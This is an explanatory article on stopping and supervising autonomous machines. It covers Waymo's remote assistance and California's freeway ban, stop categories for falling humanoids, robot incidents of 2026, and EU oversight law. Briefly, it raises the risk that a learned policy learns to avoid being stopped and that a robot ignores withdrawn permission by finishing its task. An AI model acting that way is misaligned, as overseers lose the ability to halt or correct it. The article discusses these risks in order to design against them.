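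That stops working when the same event causes many cars to need help at once. If 1,000 cars send requests within a few seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute, and the last car waits about seven minutes. Answering them all within a minute would take 500 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. The wait could be longer, because not every agent is trained for every kind of request.

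Something like this happened during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) mentions that Waymo cars shut down during the outage. Waymo said afterward that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation, and that a spike in these requests had caused a backlog.

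Waymo forecasts demand for remote assistance by city and time of day, and moves work to another centre if one goes down. Zoox, a competitor owned by Amazon, told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and will take cars out of service if necessary. Taking cars out of service works when demand rises gradually, but it comes too late for cars that are already at a dark junction.

As a last resort, a car can find a safe place to stop without human help. Companies present this as proof that their cars don't depend on remote staff. Stopping protects the passengers, and one parked car causes little trouble, but a few hundred can block streets that ambulances and fire engines need. A better remedy is to reduce the number of requests that cars send to remote staff, for example by letting cars pass dark traffic lights without confirmation. However, each request that engineers eliminate also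 removes a check on the car's decisions.

### California's freeway order

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into a closed section of Route 101. The next day, another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

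After similar incidents in May, Waymo had paused its freeway service, recalled its fleet to correct the software and resumed the service from late July. The department concluded that the correction had not worked.

Waymo's overall safety figures are consistent with the order. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports the company's claim that over 270 million miles its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Most crashes happen outside closed lanes, so a car can have a good average and still seriously endanger people working in one.

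The incidents also show a weakness of supervision on request. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the recall filing after the May incidents gave two possible reasons a car might enter a construction zone at speed. It might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it might fail to recognise the zone. If a car doesn't recognise a closed lane, there is nothing to trigger a request for help, and Waymo's agents don't watch for errors the car doesn't detect. The press accounts don't mention whether any of the cars requested help in November. On Interstate 280, highway patrol officers had to block the car with their own vehicles, and the patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

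An attentive person in the driver's seat would probably have noticed the cones or the patrol cars, whereas a remote assistant misses any failure the car doesn't report. That doesn't make Uber's arrangement better overall, because a monitor who gets bored misses rare failures.

The same article reports that California regulations adopted in April 2026 allow the department to restrict part of a company's driverless service, as it did here, and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. The department's regulations also set training requirements for remote staff, which Zoox told Markey it meets. There are no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey's office has announced a bill that would cover the staff's location and qualifications, communication delays, and reporting, but neither the bill nor California's rules would help when a car fails to request assistance.

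The order has no end date. The department will lift it once Waymo demonstrates that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The order was still in force on 19 November, and Waymo had also suspended its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order doesn't apply. The company is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who have to stay alert even though they seldom need to intervene.

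## Stopping a humanoid that falls when its power is cut

A two-legged robot needs power to stand, unlike a self-driving car, which can usually pull over and stay stopped without power. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). If one loses power, "it can fall over and crush you", Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told Mint. Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had killed or seriously hurt anyone.

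### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from an arm maker's manual, applies them to robots:

- **Category 0** removes the power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the robot to a controlled halt, then removes the power.
- **Category 2** brings the robot to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

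An arm bolted to a table and moving at one metre per second can be stopped in three ways. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power and spring-loaded brakes, which electricity had been holding open, clamp the joints. The arm may stray from its planned path as it stops, and the gripper may drop what it holds. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm before the brakes close. At 5 metres per second squared, slowing to a halt takes 0.2 seconds and ten centimetres. A category 2 stop slows the arm the same way, but the motors then hold it in place, so it can resume at once. After any of these stops, the arm is motionless and still attached to the table.

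A 90-kilogram walking robot falls over in a category 0 stop. Brakes in its legs wouldn't prevent this, because it is often halfway through a step and would topple with its joints locked. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, the fall releases 90 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 800 joules. A stiff pole 1.7 metres tall, starting from a five-degree lean, would reach the floor in about 1.2 seconds, with its top moving at 7 metres per second. A real robot's knees would fold, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a person standing next to it would have about a second to get clear.

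In a category 1 stop, the robot has to reach a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling, before its power is cut. If it is in mid-stride, it may need another step or two before it can begin lowering itself. The motors stay live throughout, so if the fault is in the balance software, the robot may keep kicking instead of sitting down.

In a category 2 stop, the robot stays on its feet. It looks still, but its software keeps correcting its balance, and a push can make it step or swing its arms. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary, this kind of stop may not be used when there is danger, only to change the operating mode.

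That leaves the category 1 stop, which works only if the robot can still sit down. Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng*, a Vietnamese news report, notes that a robot that cuts its motors after a collision may fall on somebody, while one that leaves them running to recover its balance may keep moving with great force if its software is faulty.

### A person's stop and a sensor's stop

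Robot makers also distinguish stops by what triggers them. A person triggers an emergency stop, and Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function* requires that one person's action be enough to trigger it. A protective stop usually starts automatically, for example when a sensor detects somebody entering the robot's space. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (ManualsLib) allows either type to be a category 0 or a category 1 stop. It treats the emergency stop only as an addition to other safeguards. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot cell to have both types of stop, independent of each other.

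An emergency stop lasts until someone deliberately resets it, whereas a protective stop may end when the sensor clears, which can be dangerous. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor cleared, and the robot resumed its path and hit him.

A fixed arm can have its emergency button on a nearby post. A walking robot may be across the room from any post, and somebody who presses a button on its back has to come within reach of its arms. A wireless button solves this as long as a person carries it and the radio link holds. If the link fails, the robot should stop, since the wireless button would no longer work. For a humanoid, this should be a controlled stop, because a category 0 stop would drop the robot on the floor every time the connection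 failed.

### Why the learned policy doesn't control the stop

Engineers normally build the stop as a separate circuit that works whatever the robot's main software is doing. OSHA notes that the parts of a control system that perform safety functions must meet stricter design and testing requirements than the rest.

A learned policy could hardly meet the reliability requirements for a safety function. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by level, and at level 3 a function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours on average. If a robot runs for n hours without such a failure, we can be about 95% sure that the true rate is below 3/n per hour. Showing that a policy meets level 3 by testing alone would therefore take 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 3,400 years for one robot. Training also keeps changing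 the policy, so the test would have to start again after every update. A relay that cuts the power has few parts, its failures are well understood, and it stays the same while the policy learns.

There is also a danger that a policy learns to avoid being stopped, which matters less if it has no influence on the circuit.

This separation is easy for a category 0 stop, because any relay can cut the power. Sitting down is harder to separate, because it takes sensors, balance and coordinated movement of many joints. One solution would be a tested sitting routine that training never changes, plus an independent timer that cuts the power after, say, three seconds. The timer guarantees that the motors stop, but the robot will fall if it hasn't sat down by then.

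Chip makers are now selling hardware for this purpose. NVIDIA presents Halos for Robotics as a complete safety system and claims that its processor contains a "safety island" with its own power and clocks, physically isolated from the part that runs the AI. The company also claims that this component is capable of level 3, but a robot maker would still have to show that the sensors, joints and sitting routine are good enough.

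Amit Goel, who runs Nvidia's robotics ecosystem, told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" have to exchange information often, so that the robot stops when conditions are unsafe and keeps working when they are safe. A robot that stopped whenever anyone was in the room would be safe but useless. Yet the more the safety system depends on a trained network to recognise people, the harder it is to prove that the system is reliable.

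### Sitting down, folding up and having no legs

The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot that weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms). Its founder, David Reger, told Mint that if the robot detects a problem such as an unresponsive knee, it tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses in on itself like an imploding building. This keeps the fall within a small area, which helps a person standing a metre and a half away but not one leaning over the robot.

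Digit 5, a robot Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, is meant to act before anything has gone wrong. It uses cameras to look for people, and when it detects one, it moves out of the way, stands still or sits down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, said the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

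Lowering the robot early makes sense. If sitting brings its centre of mass down from 0.9 metres to 0.4, a later fall releases less than half as much energy, and the power can be cut without causing a fall. But the robot has to detect the person in time, and somebody who comes round a corner two steps away may reach it while it is still lowering itself. The account of Digit 5 also rests on Agility's announcement and a promotional video. Earlier, according to Mint, Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory were working inside a Plexiglas cage, which suggests that much remains to be proved.

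The company Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robot's arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. This seems the better solution for a warehouse with flat floors, because the emergency stop can cut the power without making the robot fall.

### The mishaps of 2026

The year's best-known incidents mostly involved performing robots. In March, a dancing robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, smashed plates and scattered chopsticks. Three waiters held it by a strap at its neck and dragged it away while its legs kept moving, according to HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*. NBC's technology analyst Joanna Stern said that it should have had a kill switch but that the staff didn't seem to know how to use it. One employee held the robot with one hand and her phone with the other, apparently looking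 for the controls in an app, according to Jacobs in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*.

Haidilao denied that the robot had malfunctioned. The chain said that it was performing a programmed dance, but that staff had moved it closer to a table than usual because a customer asked.

In June, a robot thought to be a Unitree G1 kicked a small child in the stomach during a martial-arts show in Xinjiang. Local press reported no serious injury, according to Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026). Prada (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot had been working "as intended".

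Two more videos spread in September. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports that a humanoid kicked the remote control out of its engineer's hands, and that he had to retrieve it before he could regain control. Nobody was hurt, and the developers did not announce a cause. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a robot, which then moved towards him, kicking and flailing, until staff restrained it. Many viewers took this for revenge. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) points out that the movements could have come from the robot's programming, from sensors that detected the push, or from a remote operator.

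Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026), a November round-up, also describes a G1 that turned unexpectedly during a dance and hit a child in the face with an outstretched arm. The G1 weighs 35 kilograms, so a 90-kilogram robot making the same movement could do much more harm. Landymore's August article, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (2026), describes a robot that damaged only itself. It was training for a competition in China when it ran into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks.

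Viral videos of humanoids hitting people show which safeguards were missing, but they can't show how often this happens because people rarely film or share uneventful hours. Infobae attributes most such incidents to technical faults or programming errors, but in Cupertino and Xinjiang the operators' side said the robots had done what they were programmed to do. If so, a fault-detection system would have found nothing wrong with the robots. The people were too close, and a barrier or a sensor that triggers a protective stop would have helped more than a better balance controller.

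Two cases involved problems with the stop controls. In Cupertino the staff couldn't find or didn't use them, and in the September demonstration the control was within reach of the robot's foot. The first problem is an old one. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts a 1981 death in which the victim's colleagues didn't know how to switch the robot off. By contrast, according to Infobae, another worker pressed the emergency stop when a factory robot pinned an engineer at Tesla's plant in Austin, Texas, some years ago.

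### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, is suing the company in California. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel alleges the company fired him in September 2025 after he warned executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also claims that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company gutted a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors.

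Another claim linked to the case is that Figure dropped work on its emergency stop. It calls for more caution than the rest because Thubron's account of the lawsuit doesn't include it. In response to the lawsuit as a whole, Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court.

If the emergency-stop claim were true, it would matter even for a robot with a working button, because certification is how someone outside the engineering team checks that the button still works when other parts have failed.

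### What the standards and laws require

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other the finished installation, including its tools, fences and sensors. The standard calls for emergency and protective stops and specifies how reliable safety functions must be. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. The US version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Mattalian (2026) discusses it, among other standards, with the industry association A3 in *How New Global Robot Safety Standards Can Impact Manufacturers*.

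The standard suits machines that are safe once they are motionless and without power. According to Mint, an ISO expert panel is working on a standard for robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1, and expects to publish it by mid-2028. Until then, each maker decides what counts as a safe stop for its own robot, and buyers have no common test for comparing Neura's collapse with Agility's sitting posture. Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

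The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an emergency stop to halt a dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". A category 0 stop that makes a 90-kilogram humanoid fall next to a worker would be hard to reconcile with that wording, though the regulation doesn't prescribe what a humanoid should do instead.

The regulation also introduces a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines, which travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. A supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely, including alerts about dangerous situations that call for intervention. The only commands the supervisor may give through this function are to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not operate if the function is not active.

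For a humanoid, "move it to a safe position and state" is the useful part, because it gives the supervisor an alternative to cutting the power. The duty to alert the supervisor is harder to meet. A robot can alert the supervisor to a failing knee, but in Xinjiang the robot apparently had nothing to report. Waymo's cars have shown the same limitation, because they can't request help with a hazard they haven't recognised.

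Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what it can and can't do, detect anomalies, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". Simply cutting the power to a humanoid standing close to people doesn't meet this requirement, because the robot would fall.

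Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. For machinery, the amendments appear to leave these duties mainly to the Machinery Regulation, with equivalent AI requirements to follow under that law. If so, Article 14 will apply to a factory humanoid only indirectly. Its maker should check the final text before relying on either date.

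None of these European rules would have applied to the incidents in California, China and Russia. The Machinery Regulation would cover a dancing robot in a European restaurant, but Article 14 probably would not, because entertainment is not among the Act's high-risk uses.

### Robots that are still learning

Both European laws are less strict about robots in training. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Machinery Regulation exempts machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories. A laboratory that trains an ordinary commercial arm can't rely on the Machinery Regulation's exemption, and employers must protect their staff even when an exemption applies. If a robot keeps learning after it is sold, the Machinery Regulation requires that it stay within its defined task and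 space and that people be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

The lighter treatment applies during a risky period. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during assembly, installation and testing rather than normal operation. In those phases, as in a policy's first hour of practice, people are close to the machine and its movements are less predictable.

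OSHA advises keeping a robot below 250 millimetres per second while programming it by hand. Suppose a supervisor takes half a second to press the stop, and the arm slows at 5 metres per second squared. At one metre per second, the arm travels 50 centimetres before the press and another 10 while slowing down. At 250 millimetres per second, the total is about 13 centimetres. However, a policy that has to work fast can't practise only at low speed. People could instead stay out of reach while it practises, but in the plug session the operator reached in 450 times to put the cable back. Each time would need a protective stop that ends only after the operator has withdrawn.

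OSHA also recommends an enabling device, a switch that lets the robot move only while the programmer holds it. Letting go of the SpaceMouse in the plug session instead returns control to the policy, so an operator who drops it in alarm would set the arm moving on its own again. A takeover control is therefore no substitute for an emergency stop, although the same person uses both during training.

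The simplest way to keep a humanoid from falling when its power is cut is to hang it from a frame. A cable then holds the robot's weight, so a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, is as safe as it is for a robot arm. Infobae describes a laboratory video in which a robot hanging from a hook suddenly flailed its arms at two technicians, who turned it away and disconnected it. Because of the hook, they didn't have to worry about the robot falling, but it didn't protect them from the arms, and they should have been standing further back.

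### A button that nobody can press in time

A stop button satisfies Article 14 only in part, because it serves only the last ability on the article's list. The earlier abilities concern recognising that something is wrong. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On this reading, a restaurant whose staff had to search an app for the controls would fail the duty even if the button worked.

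Training the staff wouldn't be enough either. A kick is over in a fraction of a second, so a supervisor who takes half a second to react will usually press the button after the child has been hit. People also become less attentive when they watch a machine that seldom fails. The supervisor of a balancing robot has a harder decision than the supervisor of a robot arm, because pressing the button too readily can cause a fall. A button that starts a controlled descent is safer and makes the decision easier, because a false alarm then wastes only a few seconds and the supervisor can press early.

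When there is no time for human judgement, safety has to depend on a barrier or an automatic protective stop. Article 14 allows this, since makers can build oversight measures into the system, but it sets no reaction times. A company could claim compliance by providing a prominent button and a training course, and a regulator or court would have to establish that nobody could have used the button in time.

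### When permission ends in the middle of a task

A supervisor may also withdraw a robot's permission to act when nothing is dangerous or broken, for example because the shift has ended or somebody has found a mistake in the instructions. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should treat such a withdrawal separately from a fault or a hazard, because an action can be safe and still be unauthorised. Stopping halfway through a physical action can also create risks, and he recommends that companies define approved exit states in advance.

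Suppose a humanoid is carrying a 20-kilogram box across an aisle when its permission ends. If it sits down immediately, it may drop the box or block the aisle, but if it finishes the delivery, it ignores the loss of permission. It could reasonably set the box down at the nearest marked place, step out of the aisle, sit, and switch off its motors. If a person comes close on the way, a protective stop should take priority over this sequence. If a knee fails, the robot should fold up where it is.

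If the withdrawal happens because a supervisor no longer trusts the learned policy, that policy shouldn't carry out the exit. The fixed routine that handles sitting can take over, even if that leaves the box in an inconvenient place. The exit also needs a time limit, or the robot could keep working indefinitely as part of finishing up.

Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing permission at random points in the task and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. He would also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit. Random timing matters because a robot that stops neatly between boxes may still fall when it has one foot in the air and both hands full. If it passes 200 such tests without falling, its true fall rate is probably below 1.5%. That is still high for a 90-kilogram robot that works among people, so the robot should be on a cable for the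 first few hundred tests.
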